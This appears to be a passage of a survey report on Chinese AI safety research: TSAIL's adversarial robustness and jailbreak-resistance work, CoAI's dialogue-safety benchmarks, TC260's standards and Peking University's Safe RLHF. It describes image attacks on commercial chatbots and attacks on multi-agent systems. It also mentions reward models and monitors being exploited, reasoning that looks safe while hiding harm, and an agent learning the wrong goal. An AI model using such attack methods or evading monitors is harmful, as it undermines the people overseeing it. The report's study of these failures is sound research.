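Here *w* stands for the model's weights, which training adjusts. The pair (*x*, *y*) is an image and its correct label from the training data *D*, and E means the average over that data. The loss *L* measures how wrong the model is about an image, and is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. The inner "max" represents the attacker, who looks for the image with the largest loss among all those within ε of the original. The outer "min" represents the defender, who chooses the weights that make this worst loss as small as possible on average. When ε is zero, the attacker can't change the image, and the formula describes ordinary training.

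Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. In practice, the training program changes the image in a few steps that raise the loss, moves it back into the permitted range if it has gone outside, and then updates the weights on the resulting image. Liu and colleagues used three steps. Each takes about as much computation as a normal training step, so the procedure takes roughly four times as much as ordinary training. If the attack in the inner step is weak, the model may learn to resist that attack and little else.

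### What the image benchmarks found

Dong and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 16 models in 2019, half of them on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories. These are results for five of the models against an attack that takes many small steps, knows the model's weights and has a budget of 8/255:

| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.6% | 0.0% |
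| Compressing the image before classifying it | 80.9% | 3.2% |
| Several classifiers trained to differ from one another | 94.1% | 12.2% |
| Adversarial training, standard version | 87.3% | 48.3% |
| Adversarial training, variant called TRADES | 84.9% | 56.8% |

The ordinary model classified more than 90% of images correctly without an attack and none correctly under attack. Changing a typical image by about half a brightness level out of 255 was enough to fool it. With adversarial training, models classified about half of the images correctly under attack, but their ordinary accuracy fell by five to eight points. TSAIL's own method, which used several classifiers, was only 12.2% accurate under attack, so the group did not arrange the benchmark to favor its work.

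Keeping the weights secret gave the ordinary model little protection. Attackers who could see only its output probabilities also reduced its accuracy to zero, using up to 20,000 queries. Dong and colleagues also found that the ranking of the defences could change with the budget. TRADES beat the standard version at small budgets and lost to it at large ones. They therefore recommended plotting accuracy over a range of budgets, since a researcher who reports a single point can choose the one that favours a new method.

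The best figures were higher by 2023, but they don't show how much the field had improved, because the budget was half that of 2019 and the images were different. Liu and colleagues, from Tsinghua, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Alibaba, RealAI and other institutions, tested 55 models on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. On a sample of 1,000 images, their best adversarially trained model had 79.7% ordinary accuracy and 62.3% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255. An older type of network with the same training had 67.0% and 34.1%. Part of the progress came from newer network designs and part from ordinary training tricks, such as blending pairs of images, which alone added about five points for one model.

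Adversarial training made most of the models worse at handling unusual images that nobody had tampered with. One large network scored 41.3% on a set of difficult natural photographs after ordinary training, and 14.1% after adversarial training. It did slightly better on sketches and images in altered styles, which fits the idea that adversarial training teaches a model to rely more on shape, but worse on viewpoints and objects it had rarely seen. Some Vision Transformers, unlike the other networks, improved on average. At least for image classifiers, training that makes a model more resistant to attacks can evidently make it less reliable on unexpected images.

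### From classifiers to chatbots

Chatbots that accept pictures gave the group a new target for its old methods. In *How Robust Is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (2023), Dong, Zhu and colleagues took 100 images from the dataset of the 2017 competition, altered them using models they could inspect, and asked commercial chatbots to describe them. An attack succeeded if the chatbot got the main object wrong. The attacks worked on 22% of the images for Google's Bard, 26% for Microsoft's Bing Chat, and 86% for ERNIE Bot, made by the Chinese company Baidu. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) cites the Bard figure as evidence that text filters do not protect a model from attacks through images.

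The 22% success rate against Bard is better read as a minimum, because the attackers relied on transferability alone, as in 2017. When the ordinary classifier failed completely in 2019, the attackers knew the model's weights or could query it thousands of times. The chatbots of 2023 are long out of service, and the rates don't measure how vulnerable current products are. *The State of AI Safety in China* listed the study, along with the group's work on GPT-4V, as robustness research on frontier models, but the classifier papers that made the study possible fell outside the scope of the database.

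The same edition described a study in which TSAIL used a team of chatbots to imitate attackers and probe systems of several cooperating agents. Attacks on these systems can cause broader failures than a wrong label, because one misled agent can pass bad instructions to the others.

The group's benchmarks broadened in a similar way. MultiTrust, which Zhang Yichi, Dong, Zhu and colleagues released in 2024, used 32 tasks to test 21 models that handle both text and images. It covered truthfulness, safety, fairness and privacy as well as robustness. Adding an irrelevant picture to a question could make a model more likely to reveal private information or express a bias, a finding that would have made no sense for a classifier. Even the commercial models remained vulnerable to adversarial images and to jailbreaks that combined text with pictures.

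The old definition did not work for text. A pixel value can move from 100 to 103, but a word cannot be changed by a small numerical step that nearly preserves its meaning. More importantly, a person trying to jailbreak a chatbot can use any prompt that produces the forbidden answer, so there is no natural limit ε on the size of the change. There is also no single correct label *y*, because many different refusals are acceptable, and so are many helpful answers to a harmless question that mentions poison. Researchers have to ask a person or another model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and both make mistakes.

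The group's concern with the worst case carried over to language models. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), members of the group attacked defended models with full knowledge of their weights and found that most defences without a random element had close to zero worst-case robustness, much like the ordinary image classifier six years earlier. Most of the defences that had looked good against published jailbreaks had not been tested against attacks designed specifically for them.

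### Training models to recognise harm

In 2025 the group put more of its effort into training the models themselves. That February, Zhang, Dong, Zhu and colleagues introduced STAIR. They observed that many chatbots have learned to refuse by reflex, so they may refuse a harmless question that contains an alarming word and answer a dangerous one disguised in an unfamiliar way. STAIR trains a model to work through a request step by step and consider the risk before it answers.

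The training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples to reason in a fixed, step-by-step format. In the second, it produces many alternative continuations at each step, in a branching search like those used by game-playing programs. A score combining safety and helpfulness shows which branches lead to better answers, and the model learns to prefer the better step to the worse one. The procedure is then repeated with the improved model. This is close to the preference training behind RLHF, except that the comparisons are between single reasoning steps and the model generates them itself.

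The STAIR models, when given extra search at answer time, resisted popular jailbreaks about as well as Claude 3.5, a leading American model of the time. They also kept more of their helpfulness than models trained to refuse directly. This trade-off between safety and helpfulness resembles the one between robustness and ordinary accuracy in adversarial training. Peking University's Safe RLHF addresses it by scoring help and harm separately. But the STAIR jailbreak tests used a fixed set of attacks, and the 2017 contest had shown that a defence's average performance can be far better than its worst case.

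DeepSeek's R1, an open model released in January 2025 that writes out its reasoning before it answers, made the subject more pressing because reasoning can weaken a model's safeguards. A study by another team, from China and Singapore, found that reasoning models able to handle images were about 37% more likely to be jailbroken than the models they were built from, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. The final answer was still safe in roughly 16% of the cases where the reasoning was unsafe.

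Zhang, Dong and colleagues responded in April 2025 with RealSafe-R1, a set of safer versions of the smaller models that DeepSeek had derived from R1. They instructed R1 on when to refuse, collected 15,000 examples of its reasoning under those instructions, and trained the smaller models on them. Because the examples were in R1's own style, the training did little damage to the models' ability in mathematics and code. The team released the weights, making this one of the group's few safeguards that people can download and use. Its effect on safety depends on whether developers choose it, because the less careful originals are still available and people with bad intentions have good reason to use them.

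Later in 2025, members of the group studied the safety of models' reasoning as well as their answers. In *Towards Safe Reasoning in Large Reasoning Models via Corrective Intervention*, they reported that a model could write harmful material in its reasoning and then give a harmless reply. They trained models on pairs in which a step towards complying with a harmful request was replaced by one that recognised the danger. This matters for services that show users the reasoning, and it may matter for oversight, since someone who checks only the final answer can miss harmful reasoning. But if training makes reasoning look safe without changing what the model would do, people who read it for warning signs will learn less from it.

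### Robots as the next target

Research on older kinds of robustness has continued outside TSAIL, and some of it now concerns robots. A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction such as "put the carrot in the bowl", and produces movements for a robot arm. An early mistake can push the arm off course, and later movements make the error worse. In *STRONG-VLA*, Xie, Yan and colleagues (2026) from Westlake, Zhejiang and Xidian universities tested such models with 28 kinds of disturbance, 12 in the instruction and 16 in the image. The Cognitive Revolution presents the paper as a sequel to *When Alignment Fails*, the November 2025 study of attacks on robot models, that adds a remedy.

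The remedy separates two aims that adversarial training combines, robustness and precision. The model trains first on disturbed instructions and then on disturbed images, moving from mild cases to severe ones, and finally on clean data to recover its precision. Xie and colleagues argue that the two aims interfere with each other because a robot needs to notice fine detail in a clean image and ignore it in a corrupted one. Because no single ε covers both words and pictures, they also had to invent a severity scale for each type of disturbance, such as the ratio of gibberish to instruction length.

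These are the success rates in simulation for OpenVLA, one of the three models in the study. "Mixed training" means training on clean and disturbed data together.

| Disturbance | Original model | Mixed training | STRONG-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, types seen in training | 47.1% | 65.6% | 68.1% |
| Instructions, new types | 44.9% | 52.7% | 55.8% |
| Images, types seen in training | 47.0% | 51.1% | 51.3% |
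| Images, new types | 68.6% | 67.4% | 68.6% |

Most of the gain over the original model comes from training on disturbed data, and the separate stages add at most about three points. Performance on new types of image disturbance is no better than the original's. In a separate comparison using strong random noise, OpenVLA succeeded 1.0% of the time with STRONG-VLA and 60.9% with a rival method that had trained on heavier noise. This is overfitting to the disturbances used in training, a problem the 2017 contest report described for adversarial training.

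The tests on a real robot arm used only ten attempts per setting. When the task was to put a carrot in a bowl and the instruction contained misleading or meaningless text, the retrained model succeeded every time and the original never did. With the same kinds of text, both models usually failed to put a cube on a plate, with one success in ten for the original and two for the retrained model. Without any disturbance, the retrained model placed the cube six times and the original eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

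Xie and colleagues file the paper under "security and privacy", but most of the disturbances they use, such as a dirty lens, a badly calibrated camera or errors in speech recognition, can occur without an attacker. STRONG-VLA also draws its disturbances from a prepared list instead of searching for the one that would most harm the particular model, so it leaves out the inner "max" of adversarial training. Its results therefore describe performance under plausible disturbances, and a determined attacker could probably do more damage.

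### Is robustness research safety research?

Most of TSAIL's work is security under the rule Zhao borrows, because the threat comes from outside the system. But the link to advanced AI predates ChatGPT. Kurakin and colleagues wrote in 2018 that similar weaknesses might let attackers "compromise and control highly powerful AIs", and they called robustness an important part of the AI safety problem. Zhu and five of his colleagues were co-authors, though the sentence appears in the general introduction and may reflect the views of the Google organisers more than theirs.

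In that scenario the developers lose control to another person. Robustness is less directly relevant to loss of control in the usual sense, which needs no attacker. The best argument for a connection is that developers use some models to supervise others, and the supervising models need to be robust. During RLHF, a chatbot can drift towards strange answers that only the reward model rates highly. The chatbot then acts as the attacker in the min-max formula, even if it has no intention to cheat. A monitor that checks an agent for dangerous behaviour can fail in the same way. More robust reward models and monitors would make it easier to keep a capable system under control, and many of the methods for testing such models came from research on image classifiers.

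The formula's connection to loss of control is limited, because it takes the correct label *y* as given and covers only whether the model can be made to miss it. With loss of control, the worry is that the system has learned the wrong aim, or pursues the right one by unacceptable means. A model can be extremely hard to fool and still have a bad objective. It could also behave well throughout testing and badly afterwards on ordinary inputs, with no attacker involved, and measuring robust accuracy would not detect this.

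Liu and colleagues' results on natural photographs show that resistance to small, deliberate changes does not guarantee good behaviour in unfamiliar situations either. This weakens a common argument for counting all robustness work as safety work, which is that a robust system is more dependable in general.

STAIR and RealSafe-R1 are called alignment research, but they mostly protect against misuse, in which a malicious user seeks a harmful answer. The training leaves open whether a model would accept correction or shutdown. TSAIL's move from classifiers to language models brought it much closer to the concerns of frontier safety, but the group kept its original interest in people who attack or abuse a system. In TSAIL's case, at least, an increase in alignment papers is weak evidence of more concern about loss of control.

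## From dialogue safety to content rules: Tsinghua's conversational AI group

Another Tsinghua group, Conversational AI (CoAI), began studying safety through its work on chatbots. Before ChatGPT, its leader Huang Minlie and his colleagues were studying replies that insult, mislead or endanger the user, which a chatbot can produce even when no one is attacking it. Huang also led the safety research at Tsinghua's Foundation Model Research Center, according to *The State of AI Safety in China*.

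### Replies that are unsafe only in context

In *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) used the term "context-sensitive unsafety" for chatbot replies that are harmless on their own but unsafe in context, such as "I think so" in response to a racist remark. They divided it into six kinds: offending the user, ignoring a sign that the user is in danger, giving medical advice without being qualified, agreeing with something toxic, expressing a biased opinion, and taking sides on a sensitive topic. In one example of ignored danger, a user asks whether suicide is the only way out and the chatbot calls it a pretty good option.

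The group's dataset, DiaSafety, contains 11,492 pairs of a remark and a reply, of which 5,181 are unsafe. Most of the pairs came from the American forum Reddit, so the dataset is in English. It has no examples of the sixth kind, because the group thought the definition of a sensitive topic varied too much between regions, cultures and individuals.

Existing filters did badly on these pairs. On a scale that combines missed cases and false alarms, random labels scored 51 out of 100 and Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, scored 58. CoAI's classifier scored 86 after training on DiaSafety. The labels are less reliable than that score suggests, though. Agreement among the human annotators was only 0.37 overall, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.24 on ignored danger, probably the category with the most serious consequences. The dataset was still in use in 2025, when *Do You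 Feel Comfortable?* drew on it to study chatbots that make a distressed user feel worse.

### Offensive language in Chinese

For its next dataset, the group collected 37,480 comments about race, gender and region from the Chinese platforms Zhihu and Weibo. In *COLD*, Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained a detector on most of them and compared it with other methods on the remaining 5,323, each labelled by three people.

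| Detector | Overall accuracy | Offensive comments caught | Anti-bias comments correctly passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on translated English comments | 60% | 72% | 37% |
| Baidu's commercial text filter | 63% | 22% | 83% |
| Trained on COLD | 81% | 85% | 38% |

The comparison is a little unfair to Baidu, whose filter also screens for pornography, terrorism and political sensitivity, and lets most of these comments through. But the last column shows a serious fault in the COLD detector. It flagged more than 60% of the comments that opposed prejudice, such as one saying that women often face discrimination at work and that this is wrong. A platform that used it as a filter would delete many complaints about discrimination along with discriminatory comments.

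The group also used the detector to test Chinese text generators. CPM, a general language model, produced offensive text for 32% of the prompts. EVA, a dialogue model that Huang had helped build, did so for 11%. EVA was trained on more strictly cleaned data, but its replies were also less than a third as long, which left less room for offensive text.

COLD has stayed in use longer than these models. The survey *Chinese Offensive Language Detection* (2024) warned that the dataset might no longer reflect how people insult each other online, but *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining* (2026) still uses it as its core data.

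### Ranking the chatbots of 2023

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, CoAI published a test for the new chatbots and a public leaderboard. *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the DiaSafety categories to eight ordinary scenarios: insults, discrimination, crime, sensitive topics, physical harm, mental health, privacy and property, and ethics. It also added six "instruction attacks", such as telling the model to play a terrorist, or asking for a list of gambling sites, supposedly to block them.

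Paid workers wrote 8,881 prompts by hand and earned double when a prompt succeeded in drawing out an unsafe reply. The group kept about three quarters of the prompts private, which makes it harder for developers to train for the test. An OpenAI model, InstructGPT, then judged whether each reply was safe. A model's score in a category is the percentage of its replies judged safe, and its overall score is the average of the 14 categories. These are some of the scores on the public prompts:

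| Model | Developer | Ordinary scenarios | Sensitive topics only | Instruction attacks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | 98.6 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.4 |
| ChatGLM-130B | Tsinghua and Zhipu AI | 99.0 | 93.5 | 94.2 | 96.9 |
| MiniChat | CoAI and Lingxin Intelligence | 97.1 | 90.9 | 85.7 | 92.2 |
| text-davinci-003 | OpenAI | 85.5 | 77.1 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 36.2 | 53.7 | 48.9 | 41.7 |

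The best Chinese models matched ChatGPT in ordinary conversation but fell behind it under attack. The paper states that every model scored lower under attack, but on the group's own leaderboard, six of the 12 visible models, all of them weak, scored higher under attack than in the ordinary scenarios. Perhaps they were too poor at following instructions to follow the harmful ones. CoAI was also ranking a model of its own, though others can use the public prompts to check part of the result.

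The group released another 100,000 prompts, written by a model from the human examples, for developers to use in training and testing. It withheld prompts on sensitive topics.

SafetyBench followed in September 2023. It replaced free replies with 11,435 multiple-choice questions, because a computer can mark these without judging what is harmful. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2023) took questions from existing datasets and Chinese school exams, had ChatGPT write about 3,500 more, and translated them so that every question exists in both Chinese and English. The seven categories are the eight ordinary scenarios minus sensitive topics, which they left out because the right answer to a political question might differ between the two languages.

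GPT-4 ranked first of 25 models, scoring 89.2% in Chinese and 88.9% in English. GPT-3.5 scored 80.4% and 78.8%, and the best small Chinese model, from the InternLM series, scored 78.5% and 74.4%. Random guessing would score about 37%. Chinese companies' online services refused so many questions that the group had to test them on a subset of 2,100 without highly sensitive keywords. On that subset, ChatGLM2 scored 86.8% and GPT-4 scored 89.7%. However, several of the paper's authors belonged to the Tsinghua group that had developed the ChatGLM series with Zhipu AI.

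GPT-4 did worst on bias, partly because it took factual descriptions of discrimination for discrimination, much as the COLD detector had.

A model can choose the safe answer on a multiple-choice test and still respond unsafely to an open-ended request. To see how closely the two are related, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 70 of SafetyBench's harder questions as open-ended requests and gave them to six models. The models ranked in mostly the same order, and the correlation between test scores and the share of safe responses was 0.91, though six models are very few for a correlation. The two percentages could also differ widely. One model chose the right option 23% of the time but responded safely to 76% of the open-ended requests. SafetyBench is therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often a given model will cause harm.

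### What the rules require

All this work began before China regulated chatbots. In July 2023 the government issued interim measures on generative AI, which gave companies a need for what had been a research interest. The measures apply to services open to the public and require output to uphold "core socialist values". A service that could influence public opinion must also undergo a safety assessment and register its algorithm. By mid-2025 the registry listed 3,739 generative AI tools, according to ChinAI's summary of an analysis by Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium.

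The measures did not define a passing grade. The standards committee, TC260, set one in February 2024 in its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, which lists 31 risks. People must check at least 4,000 randomly chosen samples of the training data, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. A collection of 100 million documents could therefore pass with about four million bad ones.

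Statistically, the test separates acceptable from unacceptable data reasonably well. If 3% of the data is bad, a sample of 4,000 will contain about 120 bad items and will almost certainly pass. If 5% is bad, the sample will contain about 200, give or take 14, and will pass only about once in 500 attempts. At exactly 4%, it has a roughly even chance of passing.

The test is much worse at catching rare dangers, because it counts every failure equally. A vulgar joke and a recipe for a nerve agent each count as one of the 160 allowed failures. If one document in 100,000 contained such a recipe, the chance that a sample of 4,000 included none would be (1 − 1/100,000)^4,000, or about 96%, and a sample that did include one could still pass.

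The standard also requires tests of a model's answers, and work like CoAI's is most useful here. In a manual check of at least 1,000 questions, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. Without the second limit, a chatbot that refused every question would appear safe.

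TC260 also tells developers to pay attention to long-term risks, including AI that deceives people, replicates itself or modifies itself. It sets no questions, sample or pass mark for these risks, so a company can meet every numerical requirement without anyone testing for deception.

### What became of the public benchmarks

Other teams soon built tests that resemble the official list. *CHiSafetyBench* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2024), by a different team from SafetyBench's, used 31 categories and the same five risk areas as TC260's standard: discrimination, violation of values, commercial violations, infringement of rights and the requirements of specific services. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) applied the benchmark to DeepSeek's R1 and V3 within weeks of R1's release. *ChineseSafe* (2024) has 205,034 examples, and its stated aim is to match content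 moderation on the Chinese internet.

In mid-2025 Jeffrey Ding looked up three prominent Chinese safety benchmarks for ChinAI and found that two appeared dormant. SuperCLUE, a ranking platform that posted other results every week, had last updated the project page of its safety test in January 2024. FLAMES, a test of value alignment from Shanghai, had not been updated since December 2023. Ding thought "abandoned" was too harsh a word, because companies can run a public test privately without its makers' involvement. SuperCLUE had also moved on to a separate security benchmark, built with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

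The exception was CAICT's benchmark, which produced new results every quarter. The first edition, in April 2024, included questions about a model's desire for power and hostility to humanity. A year later, the quarterly update covered only hallucination (invented facts), and Ding concluded that the scope was shrinking. In the hallucination results that ChinAI later reproduced, all 15 models invented facts more than 10% of the time.

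In March 2026, Ding acknowledged in ChinAI that he had missed CAICT's detailed tests of coding models. Concordia AI took those tests into account and still found that the results published in 2025 were narrower than the 2024 plan.

CAICT reversed course in February 2026 with version 2.0. The benchmark had covered content, resistance to attack and applications. It now also covers agents, sectors such as energy and finance, and "frontier safety", which includes self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Risks that TC260 had only mentioned are now part of an official testing programme. However, the tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new list, and Concordia AI could not tell when the rest would follow. Until CAICT publishes results on deception or loss of control, version 2.0 is mainly evidence of what it intends to test.

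### Content control or groundwork?

All this work can be read as content control under a more respectable name. TC260's list, which puts political content first, supports this reading, as do the benchmarks that copy the official categories or aim to match online censorship. CoAI's leaderboard labels the eight ordinary scenarios "content safety". The same framing can extend to new kinds of model. ChinAI reported that CAICT and Ant Group found that 6% of R1's reasoning processes touched on sensitive subjects, and called this a new type of "content security risk".

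This reading fits the market for tests better than it fits CoAI's research. DiaSafety, which consists largely of Reddit conversations, omits political topics, and so does SafetyBench. In the 2023 assessment, sensitive topics are the second-largest of the 14 categories, with 947 of the 8,881 prompts, or 11%. But most of the other categories, such as self-harm, fraud and bad medical advice, would be familiar to a safety team in any country. A Chinese company could use the group's methods both to enforce political limits and to stop its chatbot from encouraging suicide.

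On the other reading, content safety provided researchers and methods for China's later work on other risks. Zhang Zhexin, for example, worked on the 2023 assessment and was first author of SafetyBench. In December 2024 he and Huang released Agent-SafetyBench, a safety test for agents. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a study of agents that help with everyday tasks, cites it. In 2025 he led a study of how to make large reasoning models safer, which *Red Teaming Large Reasoning Models* (2025) cites. One of his co-authors was Fei Mi, who had worked on COLD at Huawei.

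Evaluators elsewhere in the field also turned from toxicity and bias towards power-seeking and misuse. But in May 2024, *The State of AI Safety in China* found that industry associations were still mainly concerned with content and data security.

The methods transfer less easily than the people. Prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, private test sets and automatic judges are useful for almost any risk, but multiple-choice questions are of little use for detecting deception, because a model hiding its aims would choose the safe option. Agents also have to be judged by their actions. CAICT's first results of 2026 covered agents that run on personal devices. Harmful text was rare, perhaps partly because of years of work on content, but many of the systems still could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

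## Alignment research at Peking University

Before working on language models, Yang Yaodong's group at Peking University studied reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize reward. Its research covered systems of several learning agents and "safe" reinforcement learning, which limits the harm an agent may do in pursuit of reward. In 2023 the group applied those limits to chatbots. Between July 2023 and June 2024 it published a dataset, a training method, a long survey of the field, a tool for correcting other models' answers, and a study of why safety training wears off.

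### From safe reinforcement learning to chatbots

Suppose a robot has to cross a room quickly without bumping into people. If it is trained on a single score, with points for speed and deductions for collisions, it may learn to accept a few bumps for a faster run. Safe reinforcement learning measures reward (here, speed) and cost (collisions) separately. It looks for the policy π (a rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected reward *J*(π) among those whose expected cost *J*ᶜ(π) does not exceed a limit *b*, so extra speed can't make up for going over the limit.

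*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) took its objective from a 2017 paper by Yinlam Chow and co-authors. The Peking University group believed it was the first to combine safe reinforcement learning with RLHF.

RLHF researchers already knew that helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict. The American company Anthropic had published preference data on both qualities in 2022. Other developers, including Meta with Llama 2, scored different qualities with separate models. Dai and colleagues objected that developers then had to balance the scores by hand.

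### BeaverTails: two questions about each answer

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) asked raters to judge helpfulness and safety separately, because the two can conflict. If a user asks how to make methamphetamine, a full recipe is the more helpful answer and a refusal is the safer one. Raters who can only say which answer is "better" have to decide for themselves how much each quality counts, and different raters will decide differently.

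More than 70 crowdworkers labelled the data in two stages. They first checked each question-and-answer pair for 14 kinds of harm, including hate speech, self-harm, terrorism, privacy violations, financial crime and animal abuse, and marked it safe only if it had none. They then ranked several answers to the same question by helpfulness and, separately, by harmlessness. One of the 14 categories covers controversial topics and politics, which come first in TC260's official list of risks.

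Raters judged the question and answer together. A question about shoplifting can be part of a safe pair if the answer warns the user about the consequences. DiaSafety, from Tsinghua's CoAI group, had studied the reverse problem, in which a reply that looks harmless becomes unsafe because of the remark before it.

The larger version of BeaverTails has 333,963 labelled prompt-answer pairs, of which 99,734 are unique, because more than three people on average labelled each one. The pairs cover 16,851 different prompts. Raters marked 55% of the labelled pairs as unsafe. They also supplied 361,903 comparisons for helpfulness and the same number for harmlessness.

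Raters agreed 82% of the time on whether a pair was safe, but only 62% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 61% on which was more harmless. Random choices would agree on about half of such comparisons. The harmlessness figure is surprisingly low, since the rules required every safe answer to rank above every unsafe one, which should have settled many comparisons in advance. Ji and colleagues acknowledged that their raters had similar cultural backgrounds, so the data may represent a narrow range of preferences.

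The dataset is licensed for research but not for commercial use. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* reused 10,000 of its examples within months, along with the two scoring models the group had released, and *Suan* (2026), a paper on safety training, still cites the dataset.

### How Safe RLHF works

Safe RLHF uses the two sets of rankings to train two scoring models. The reward model gives each answer a score *R* for helpfulness, and the cost model gives it a score *C* for harm, which is higher for more harmful answers. Dai and colleagues fitted both models to the raters' comparisons with the formula used in ordinary RLHF.

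Comparisons alone would leave the cost scale without a meaningful zero, since adding ten points to every answer's cost would not change any of the differences. Dai and colleagues fixed the zero with the safe and unsafe labels. They set *s* = +1 for a harmful answer and *s* = −1 for a harmless one, and added this term to the training loss:

−log σ(*s* · *C*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

If a harmful answer has a cost of 2, the term is 0.13. If the model wrongly gives it a cost of −2, the term is 2.13. Training therefore pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero and the costs of harmless ones below it.

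Ideally, the chatbot would earn as much reward as possible while every answer it could give had a cost of zero or less. Nobody can check every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues limited the average instead:

maximise E[*R*] subject to E[*C*] + *d* ≤ 0

E means the average over prompts and the model's answers, and a larger *d* makes the limit stricter. To solve the problem, they used a standard technique called the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ:

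min over *θ*, max over λ ≥ 0 of [ −E[*R*] + λ(E[*C*] + *d*) ]

Here *θ* stands for the chatbot's weights. In effect, training adjusts them to maximise reward minus λ times cost, while also adjusting λ. When the average cost is over the limit, λ rises and harm is penalised more heavily. When it is under the limit, λ falls and training focuses more on helpfulness.

For example, answer A has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while answer B has a reward of 2 and a cost of 0.

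| λ | Score of A (3 − 2λ) | Score of B | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 2 | A |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | B |

The preference switches at λ = 0.5, which is A's extra reward divided by its extra cost. If A were only slightly harmful, with a cost of 0.5, λ would have to exceed 2 for B to be preferred.

Suppose that training starts with λ at 0.25 and that *d* is zero. The chatbot learns to give answer A, its average cost is 2, and λ rises. Once λ passes 0.5, training favours B, the average cost falls towards zero and λ stops rising. If the developer had fixed the weight at 0.25, the chatbot would have kept giving A. A fixed weight of 0.6 would have worked just as well in this example, but the developer would have had to guess it. A very large weight would also select B, but it would make the chatbot give up useful answers elsewhere to avoid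 tiny amounts of cost.

A chatbot can meet the limit on average cost while still occasionally giving a seriously harmful answer, because one answer with a cost of 3 and three with a cost of −1 average zero. TC260's pass marks have a similar problem with rare dangers. The cost model can at least give worse answers a higher cost, if the raters' comparisons reflect how serious each harm is.

### What the method achieved

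Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that Stanford researchers had built on Meta's LLaMA, and trained it in three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the current version with prompts and added those that worked to the training set. On the group's evaluation prompts, the share of harmful answers fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% for the final model, Beaver-v3.

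In comparisons by human judges, Beaver-v3 led Alpaca by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, a model with these leads would win about 89% of comparisons for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

The BeaverTails paper has a more informative test, because it compares several ways of training the same model. GPT-4 judged how often each version beat the original Alpaca-7B:

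| Training | More helpful | More harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| Safe RLHF with harm classifiers instead of the cost model | 74.0% | 64.5% |
| One combined ranking of helpfulness and harmlessness | 65.1% | 68.6% |
| Anthropic's preference data | 64.9% | 66.2% |

Separate rankings and training the cost model on comparisons between answers both evidently helped. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 in place of λ. Very high and very low weights improved one quality but worsened the other, and even the moderate weights performed worse than Safe RLHF.

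The starting model, Alpaca, was easy to improve on because more than half of its answers to the test prompts were harmful. The group chose the prompts, and its own crowdworkers judged whether the answers were safe. The cost model used to compare all three rounds wrongly classified about one answer in seven as safe or unsafe. Dai and colleagues also restricted the method to single exchanges, so they did not test conversations in which a user works towards a dangerous request over several turns.

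Later papers have tried to give the method stronger mathematical guarantees. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on Safe RLHF but argues that it offers no formal guarantee that the trained model will meet the safety limit. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) extends the mathematics to continuing conversations and proves that its two algorithms converge on the best solution.

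*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets a stricter requirement, that every version of the model that runs during training should meet the limits, including versions that the training program tries out only to collect feedback. This is probably excessive for a chatbot in a laboratory, because only a paid rater sees a bad answer. It would matter much more for an agent that learns by acting on real computer systems.

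### A map of the field

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, the group released *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu et al., 2023), a survey of alignment research written with co-authors in China, Britain and the United States. It lists four properties of an aligned system, abbreviated as RICE. *Robustness* and *interpretability* have roughly their usual meanings, though the reasoning an interpretable system shows must also be truthful. *Controllability* means that people can direct the system and step in when necessary, including by shutting it down. *Ethicality* means that the system respects human norms and values.

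"AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey" divides the work into forward and backward alignment. Forward alignment is training, which includes learning from feedback, as in RLHF, and keeping a system aligned when conditions change. In one well-known experiment, an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game learned instead to run to the end of each level, and it often ignored the coin once researchers had moved it. The agent was still good at the game but had learned the wrong goal.

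Backward alignment means checking whether training worked and managing what it missed. It includes safety tests, interpretability, red teaming, and governance by companies, governments and outside auditors. The results change the requirements for the next round of training, so Ji and colleagues describe the whole process as a cycle.

Ji and colleagues make robustness one of alignment's goals and list adversarial training, the main defence in TSAIL's image benchmarks, among the methods of forward alignment. Concordia AI's database treats alignment and robustness as separate categories, as does a 2022 work that *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts with Ji and colleagues' survey. This difference affects how people count alignment research. Under the survey's definition, some of Zhu Jun's work on image classifiers was alignment research years before ChatGPT, and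 it would make little sense to ask whether alignment has overtaken robustness in China.

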